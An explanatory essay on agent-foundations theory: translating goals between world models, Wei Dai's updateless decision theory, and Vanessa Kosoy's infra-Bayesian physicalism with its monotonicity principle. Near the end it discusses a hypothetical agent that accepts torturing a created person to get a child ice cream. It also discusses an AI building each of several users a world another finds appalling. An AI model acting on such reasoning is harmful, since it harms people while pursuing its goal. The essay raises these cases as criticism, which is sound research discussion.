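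If a utility function depends only on $\Lambda^A$, and $\Lambda^A = g(\Lambda^B)$, then Bob can evaluate it in his model as $U(g(\Lambda^B))$. Temperature is one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples. In a gas at equilibrium, any reasonably large chunk reveals the temperature, and the details of distant chunks are approximately independent given the temperature. De Blanc's agent with a classical thermostat goal should therefore be able to translate that goal, as long as its quantum model makes the same predictions about two such chunks and explains what connects them. The lamp in the sealed box fails redundancy completely because no observation reveals its state.

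The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell let a coin of unknown bias produce two batches of 1,000 flips and ask whether heads or tails is more common in a batch. One batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer for the other, so by their theorem the bias determines the answer to within about 0.12 bits. But the guarantee weakens quickly as observations become less reliable. Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be lit or dark, and two sensors each report its state with an independent 10% chance of error. One reading leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the lamp's state, and the theorem guarantees a translation only to within 0.94 bits, although the state contains just one bit. Grouping many readings into two batches restores a useful bound.

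Some pairs of observables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if both observables determine the value of some shared feature and are independent once that feature is known. The theorem also proves that a translation exists but gives no method for finding it, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latent variables.

A related theory, condensation, deals with many observed variables at once and with latent variables that each explain some of them. Demski's *Condensation and relevance* points out that both theories start by assuming the agents agree on a few given variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments. The multiversal approach doesn't assume this, since its universes may contain no instruments.

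Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, describes informally how closely two good models should match. If the latent variables in both models are clearly separated, meaning that they bear on sufficiently different sets of observations, they should correspond one to one. Without this separation, a small group of latent variables in one model determines each latent variable in the other. His example is a random walk, in which a point moves one step up or down at each moment. One model summarises the walk by its position at the midpoint, then at the midpoints of the two halves, and so on. Another model cuts the walk at slightly different moments. No position in the first model equals a position in the second, but a few nearby positions in the second give a good estimate of each position in the first. A goal about one variable would then become a goal about several, with some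 uncertainty. Eisenstat would like less artificial examples, and he expects ordinary visual scenes to be difficult because the shape of a tree and the shapes of its branches are hard to separate.

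## Can an agent value computations instead of encoded histories?

Any two models of the world share arithmetic, since 7 × 9 is 63 whether the universe is made of cells or fields. An agent could therefore value computations without deciding what its universe is made of. Wei Dai's first version of updateless decision theory worked this way.

### Steps or outputs?

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent cares about a list of programs, $P_1, P_2, P_3, \dots$. The execution history $E_i$ is a record of everything $P_i$ does as it runs, and the utility function takes the vector $\langle E_1, E_2, E_3, \dots \rangle$ as input. If what the agent wants from one program doesn't depend on what happens in the others, the utility function splits into a weight for each program and a utility for each execution history. Our universe is one of the programs, and it contains the agent's program $S$ as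 a subroutine.

As before, the agent's choice affects every program that calls $S$. It also affects programs that call a different subroutine $S'$, as long as $S'$ always returns the same output as $S$. An agent therefore controls a copy of itself rewritten in another programming language.

This setup needs no rule for decoding strings of bits. But a goal about the physical world has to be translated into a goal about the steps of a program, and Dai lists doing this faithfully as a major open problem. The choice of encoding also returns, because two programs can compute the same function through different steps. Dai treats $S$ and $S'$ as the same when asking what the agent controls, but a utility function on execution histories can value two such programs differently.

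In an invented example, the agent gives a world program one word. If the word is "step", the program takes a grid with one glider, applies Conway's law 100 times and prints the last grid. If the word is "jump", it takes a grid with two gliders, far apart, and moves each of them 25 cells down and 25 cells right. This gives the same grid as 100 applications of the law, because each glider moves one cell down and one cell right every four generations.

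| | "Step" | "Jump" |
|---|---|---|
| Gliders in the printed grid | 1 | 2 |
| Gliders in all the grids the program computes | 101 | 4 |

An agent whose utility function depends on outputs chooses "jump", and one whose utility function depends on steps chooses "step". A utility function over steps must also specify how to count gliders. A computer needs thousands of operations to update a grid, and the goal doesn't determine whether a glider counts once per generation or once per operation. If it counts once per operation, the same run contains more gliders on a machine with simpler instructions.

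Reading only outputs removes that problem, but the way a program is written can still affect the agent's decisions. In a LessWrong discussion of a related proposal, one participant argued that a function captures a preference better than a program does, since many programs compute the same function. The participant added that an agent with limited resources may be able to prove something about one program but not about an equivalent one. Its decision could then depend on which program it uses, even though both always give the same outputs.

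### Hidden work

Kosoy's 2015 construction depends only on what programs output, which is why it gives so much weight to times with simple descriptions. Dai's question about hidden computations, in the discussion of *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, casts doubt on this extra weight, because a program that omits the first $2^{1000}$ seconds of history from its output still has to compute them before it starts printing.

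If hidden work counted, the last moment before the printing starts would get the same credit as the first moment after it, because the same program computes both, so the simply described moment would lose its advantage. If each run can contribute only a limited amount of utility, that amount is divided among the enormous number of moments in a run this long, and each counts for very little. Kosoy answered Dai's other question, about which universal machine to use, but her reply did not address this one.

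Hidden work can also change what other agents do. In a January 2011 message that he later reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, Dai considers two updateless agents, A and B, in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A has to decide within $10^{100}$ steps, while B has far more. While working out the consequences of each of its moves, B is likely to find a proof of A's move that simulates A from start to finish. A's move then no longer seems to depend on B's, so B defects. Dai called this the problem of unintentional simulation.

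Dai's tentative remedy was to let an agent choose which program to turn into and how long to think first. Both agents could turn into a program $K$ that simulates the two originals and cooperates only if both originals turn into $K$ within a time limit. Dai wrote that he was not very happy with the idea. The problem is strategic and would arise even if nobody cared what happened inside the simulation.

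### Physics and mathematics in one hypothesis

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy and Alex Appel published in 2021, attaches value to computations, but only to those that the physical universe runs. The framework builds on infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy describes in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) as a theory for learners that cannot assume their environment is among their hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. It treats every distribution in the set as possible, without ranking them, and picks the policy whose highest expected loss across the set is lowest.

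The construction starts from a finite list of programs. A computational universe $y$ assigns an output to each program on the list, and $\Gamma$ is the set of all such assignments. Most of them are false (one says that 7 × 9 is 16), but an agent with limited computing time can't rule them all out. Next comes $\Phi$, a finite set of physical states. Each theory of physics has its own $\Phi$, which may contain arrangements of cells in one theory and fields in another. A hypothesis $\Theta$ is a joint belief about the two, in the form of a set of probability distributions over pairs $(y, x)$ of a computational universe and a physical state. (Their totals may be less than 1.)

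The bridge transform adds a third item, $\alpha$, the set of computational universes that the physical facts leave open. The universe runs the computation 7 × 9 if every member of $\alpha$ gives the same result for it. If they disagree, nothing in the universe depends on the result. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), a revision for which Kosoy supplied the mathematics, explains that in that case nobody could ever have entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator, worked it out mentally or laid out 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

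A distribution over triples $(y, \alpha, x)$ belongs to the bridge transform $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ if it passes two tests:

1. The computational universe $y$ always lies in $\alpha$.
2. Take any rule $s$ that replaces each $y$ with some $s(y)$. Apply it to the triples, delete those where $s(y)$ lies outside $\alpha$, and ignore $\alpha$ in the rest. What remains must still belong to $\Theta$.

Under the second test, one can change the outputs of programs in any way without contradicting the hypothesis, as long as physics does not reveal those outputs.

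### One program and one lamp

The smallest example has a lamp that is dark or lit and a single program that outputs 0 or 1, so $\Gamma = \{0, 1\}$. The agent doesn't know which value the program outputs and assigns no probabilities to the two values.

Suppose that, under the hypothesis, the lamp is lit exactly when the output is 1. We test the triple $(0, \{0,1\}, \text{dark})$ to see whether the lamp could be dark in a universe that doesn't run the program. The rule that changes every output to 1 turns the triple into the pair $(1, \text{dark})$, which the hypothesis excludes, so the triple fails. Only $(0, \{0\}, \text{dark})$ and $(1, \{1\}, \text{lit})$ pass, and in both, the universe runs the program.

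If the lamp instead stays dark whatever the output, the hypothesis allows $(1, \text{dark})$, and the triple passes. The universe may then contain the lamp without running the program. Intermediate cases give intermediate answers:

| Chance of a lit lamp if the output is 0 | Chance if the output is 1 | Highest probability that the universe does not run the program |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
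| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the middle row, the lamp is lit with probability at least 0.2 and dark with probability at least 0.1, whatever the program outputs. These minimums add up to 0.3, the part of the lamp's behaviour that need not depend on the program. The other 0.7 is the total variation distance between the two distributions. Like Chalmers's reply to Putnam about the rock, the test depends on what the object would have done if the computation had gone differently.

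The example also shows why Kosoy needs sets of distributions. Suppose the agent gave each output a probability of 1/2 and the lamp always stayed dark. The rule that changes every output to 1 would give the pair $(1, \text{dark})$ a probability of 1, but the hypothesis gives it only 1/2. The test fails, so the program counts as running even though its output doesn't affect the lamp. Kosoy explained to a reader that with ordinary probabilities, more or less every program is always running.

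### Gliders without a format

The loss function takes only $y$ and $\alpha$ as inputs, so it doesn't refer to physical states. Kosoy considered a more obvious design, in which every theory of physics comes with a map from its own states to the terms of the agent's values. She rejected it because such a theory can include exceptions stated in those terms with little added complexity. For example, a constant of nature could double if all paperclips are red.

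For the glider maximizer, the relevant programs calculate how cells evolve under Conway's law. A finite patch of Life history counts as real if it includes every earlier cell that its cells depend on and the universe runs the programs that calculate its later cells from its earlier ones. The loss is that of the best real patch, assuming the worst about everything outside it. A laptop running Life counts as running these programs if its memory depends on their outputs, however it stores the cells. The 2015 utility function needed an encoding $f$ to identify Life histories in the universe.

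This definition also settles the choice between "step" and "jump". A computer that steps through the generations holds each of them in memory, so the whole history can count as real. A computer that jumps never works out generations 1 to 99 (assuming the agent isn't already certain of them), so they don't count as real, and neither does generation 100, because its past is missing. The goal is measured in generations, regardless of how many operations each one takes.

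A diamond maximizer needs a theory of physics in which "diamond" is defined. A history that contains diamonds is real if the universe runs the computations that simulate it under this theory. The designer could define diamond by its chemistry in classical physics or by its molecular structure in quantum mechanics. Kosoy notes that the two definitions might agree in our universe and disagree elsewhere, and thinks neither is uniquely right. The agent can thus adopt any physics without revising its goal, but someone still has to write the theory that defines the goal. Kosoy expects human values to work like diamonds, with a "theory of people" implicit in the brain. How to handle theories that involve chance was an open problem in 2021.

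The transform also locates the agent, a step that her 2015 post on physics had postponed. The agent is wherever the universe runs its program. A policy determines the program's output for a given memory only if the universe also ran the program at every earlier stage of that memory, so the agent isn't responsible for copies that somebody started with false memories.

### What do the physical states add?

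A reader of the 2021 post asked what $\Phi$ was for. The calculation drops the physical states before evaluating the loss, and the rules that decide which histories are consistent don't use them either. The reader wondered whether a prior over $\Gamma$ alone would work as well.

Kosoy replied that it would not, because the loss and the effects of a policy both depend on $\alpha$, and $\Gamma$ alone contains no information about $\alpha$. One could start from a prior over pairs $(y, \alpha)$, but it would have to be the right one, and the natural candidate favours simple theories of physics and derives the probabilities for $\alpha$ from them. She conceded that a reformulation might do without $\Phi$, though not without the bridge transform. She also denied that $\Phi$ was meant to solve the ontology problem. In her view, the framework solves it by taking pairs $(y, \alpha)$ as the correct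 ontology and translating other ontologies into this one.

Her answer supports the claim that the loss does not refer to physical objects. Physical states still matter, because they determine which hypotheses are simple and so how much weight each one gets. This means that a universal machine must still be chosen, even though the goal no longer depends on a choice of encoding.

Because theories have different physical states, the agent has to apply the transform to each theory separately, drop the physical states and only then average. The order affects which programs count as running. Suppose the lamp shows the program's output under one theory and the opposite under another. The universe runs the program under either theory. If the agent first mixed the two theories in equal parts, the lamp would be lit with probability one half whatever the output, and the universe would no longer have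 to run the program.

Whether a computation counts as running also depends on what the agent knows. If the agent's hypothesis fixes the output at 0, no allowed $\alpha$ contains 1, so the program always counts as running. Two agents with different knowledge could therefore disagree about which computations a universe runs, and so about how good it is. Kosoy responds that the agent is itself part of the universe. Once it has learned the output, its memory physically contains that fact, and another agent that knows this should agree with it. She left formalizing this argument for later work.

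The framework also bears on Dai's question about hidden work, since a computation counts wherever the universe runs it, including inside the agent's own mind. Predicting a person's suffering in full detail would make that suffering real, which the 2025 revision discusses as mindcrime. A physicalist agent can avoid this by using rough methods that narrow down the answer without fully determining it. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* warns that such caution could hinder learning, and suggests the agent might ignore what happens on one trusted computer.

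### More is never worse

For the lamp that stays dark whatever the program outputs, the triple $(0, \{0,1\}, \text{dark})$ passes the second test. The triple $(0, \{0\}, \text{dark})$ also passes, because changing its output to 1 gives a triple that the test deletes, since 1 is not in $\{0\}$. So the universe may or may not run the program. In general, the bridge transform can show that a universe runs a computation but never that it doesn't. Kosoy wanted this asymmetry because a closer look at the universe might always reveal small details that depend on further computations.

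The asymmetry restricts what the agent can want. It assumes the worst that its hypotheses allow, and they allow any computation to be running already. If it dislikes a computation, it behaves as if the damage were done. Kosoy calls the resulting condition the monotonicity principle:

$$L(y, \alpha) \le L(y, \alpha') \quad \text{whenever } \alpha \subseteq \alpha'.$$

A smaller $\alpha$ means that physics reveals more facts, so the loss can never rise when the universe runs more computations. A designer may write down a loss function that breaks this rule, but the agent will act on a corrected version. In one of Kosoy's examples, the only possible experiences are being in a red room and being in a green room. With invented numbers for an agent that hates red rooms, the correction looks like this:

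| Experiences that the universe runs | Loss as written | Loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Red only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Green only | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Each entry in the last column is the highest written loss among that row and the rows that add experiences to it. An agent that was supposed to give up a lot to avoid the red room is now indifferent to it.

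Under the framework, death is the worst outcome for an agent that cares only about its own experiences, and extra copies of itself can never do harm. For other agents, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything they care about. For them, adding a separate world can never make things worse, whatever happens in it, but most people can imagine a world that would be better not to create. About a year after publication, Kosoy called this conflict the strongest objection to the framework and said every solution she knew involved accepting something philosophically strange.

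*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, an essay on LessWrong, makes the objection with a harsher case. An agent can get a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing him for a hundred years. The essay assumes that each additional copy of identical suffering adds less badness than the one before. If the badness grows with the square root of the number of copies, the first counts for 1, but one more on top of a million adds only 0.0005. The agent assumes that the parts of the universe it hasn't observed, such as the insides of quarks, already contain vast numbers of copies of this torture and none of the ice cream, so it accepts the deal. The essay attributes the problem to infra-Bayesianism as a whole, not just the physicalist version.

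Kosoy replied in the comments that the conclusion follows only if the agent's hypotheses allow any computation to be running somewhere. Infra-Bayesian physicalism allows this so that beliefs behave well when a theory becomes more detailed. She suspects that learning requires this property but doesn't know. Another commenter wanted to change the agent's pessimism so that it expects its surroundings to drift towards disorder instead of expecting the worst case. Disorder can sometimes be an improvement. For example, someone who has marked only wrong answers on a test with five options per question should welcome random changes, because random guessing scores 20% on average.

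In 2021 Kosoy had considered several ways out. Perhaps people aren't perfect physicalists, since evolution gave them no reason to be, or perhaps the formalism contains a mistake. People who prefer death to some lives might also believe that death may not be the end. The last option was that people should accept the principle. She argued that an AI that learned its user's loss function and obeyed the principle would probably do well by the user. It would go wrong if it had to choose between the destruction of everything and something worse, but something else must already have gone badly wrong for it to face that choice. It might also create several separate worlds, some of them bad, though it would usually have no incentive to do so. One exception she noted is an AI that serves several users and builds each of them a world that another would find appalling. The essay argues strongly against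 relying on this kind of reasoning, and the exception supports that position because an AI could easily have more than one user.

### The 2025 revision

The revision removes the monotonicity principle by changing the transform. The "conservative" bridge transform starts with the members of the old one in which the universe runs as little as possible, then adds whatever is needed to form a valid hypothesis. In effect, a program counts as not running unless the hypothesis requires it to run. For the lamp that stays dark whatever happens, the old transform allowed that the universe might or might not run the program, while under the new one it doesn't. The agent can now object to a red room, because it no longer has to assume that the universe already contains one. A selfish agent with several copies can also care about all of them, whereas the 2021 version considered only the best-off copy.

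The revision also defines hypotheses directly on pairs $(y, \alpha)$, much as Kosoy had suggested in reply to the question about $\Phi$. Under a hypothesis, $y$ must lie in $\alpha$, and the hypothesis must leave a program's output uncertain unless the universe runs the program. The conservative transform can produce every such hypothesis from some set of physical states.

The new transform loses a useful property called monotonicity, which means that narrowing an agent's beliefs never introduces possibilities the transform had excluded. For example, if a program outputs 1 or 2 and a universe has only one physical state, an agent that knows nothing about the output is certain that the universe doesn't run the program. If the agent then learns that the output is 1, it becomes certain that the universe does run it. The old transform avoids this reversal because it never rules out that a program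 is running. Kosoy believes that monotonicity still describes a limit on learning, since an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one isn't.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls the lack of a learning theory the framework's biggest remaining gap. Nobody has proved a regret bound for a physicalist agent, meaning a limit on how much worse it does than an agent that knew the true hypothesis from the start. The revision also proposes searching for a list of properties that only one bridge transform satisfies. Without such a list, the designer has to choose between transforms that give different answers about which computations the same universe runs, and an agent's values can depend on that choice.
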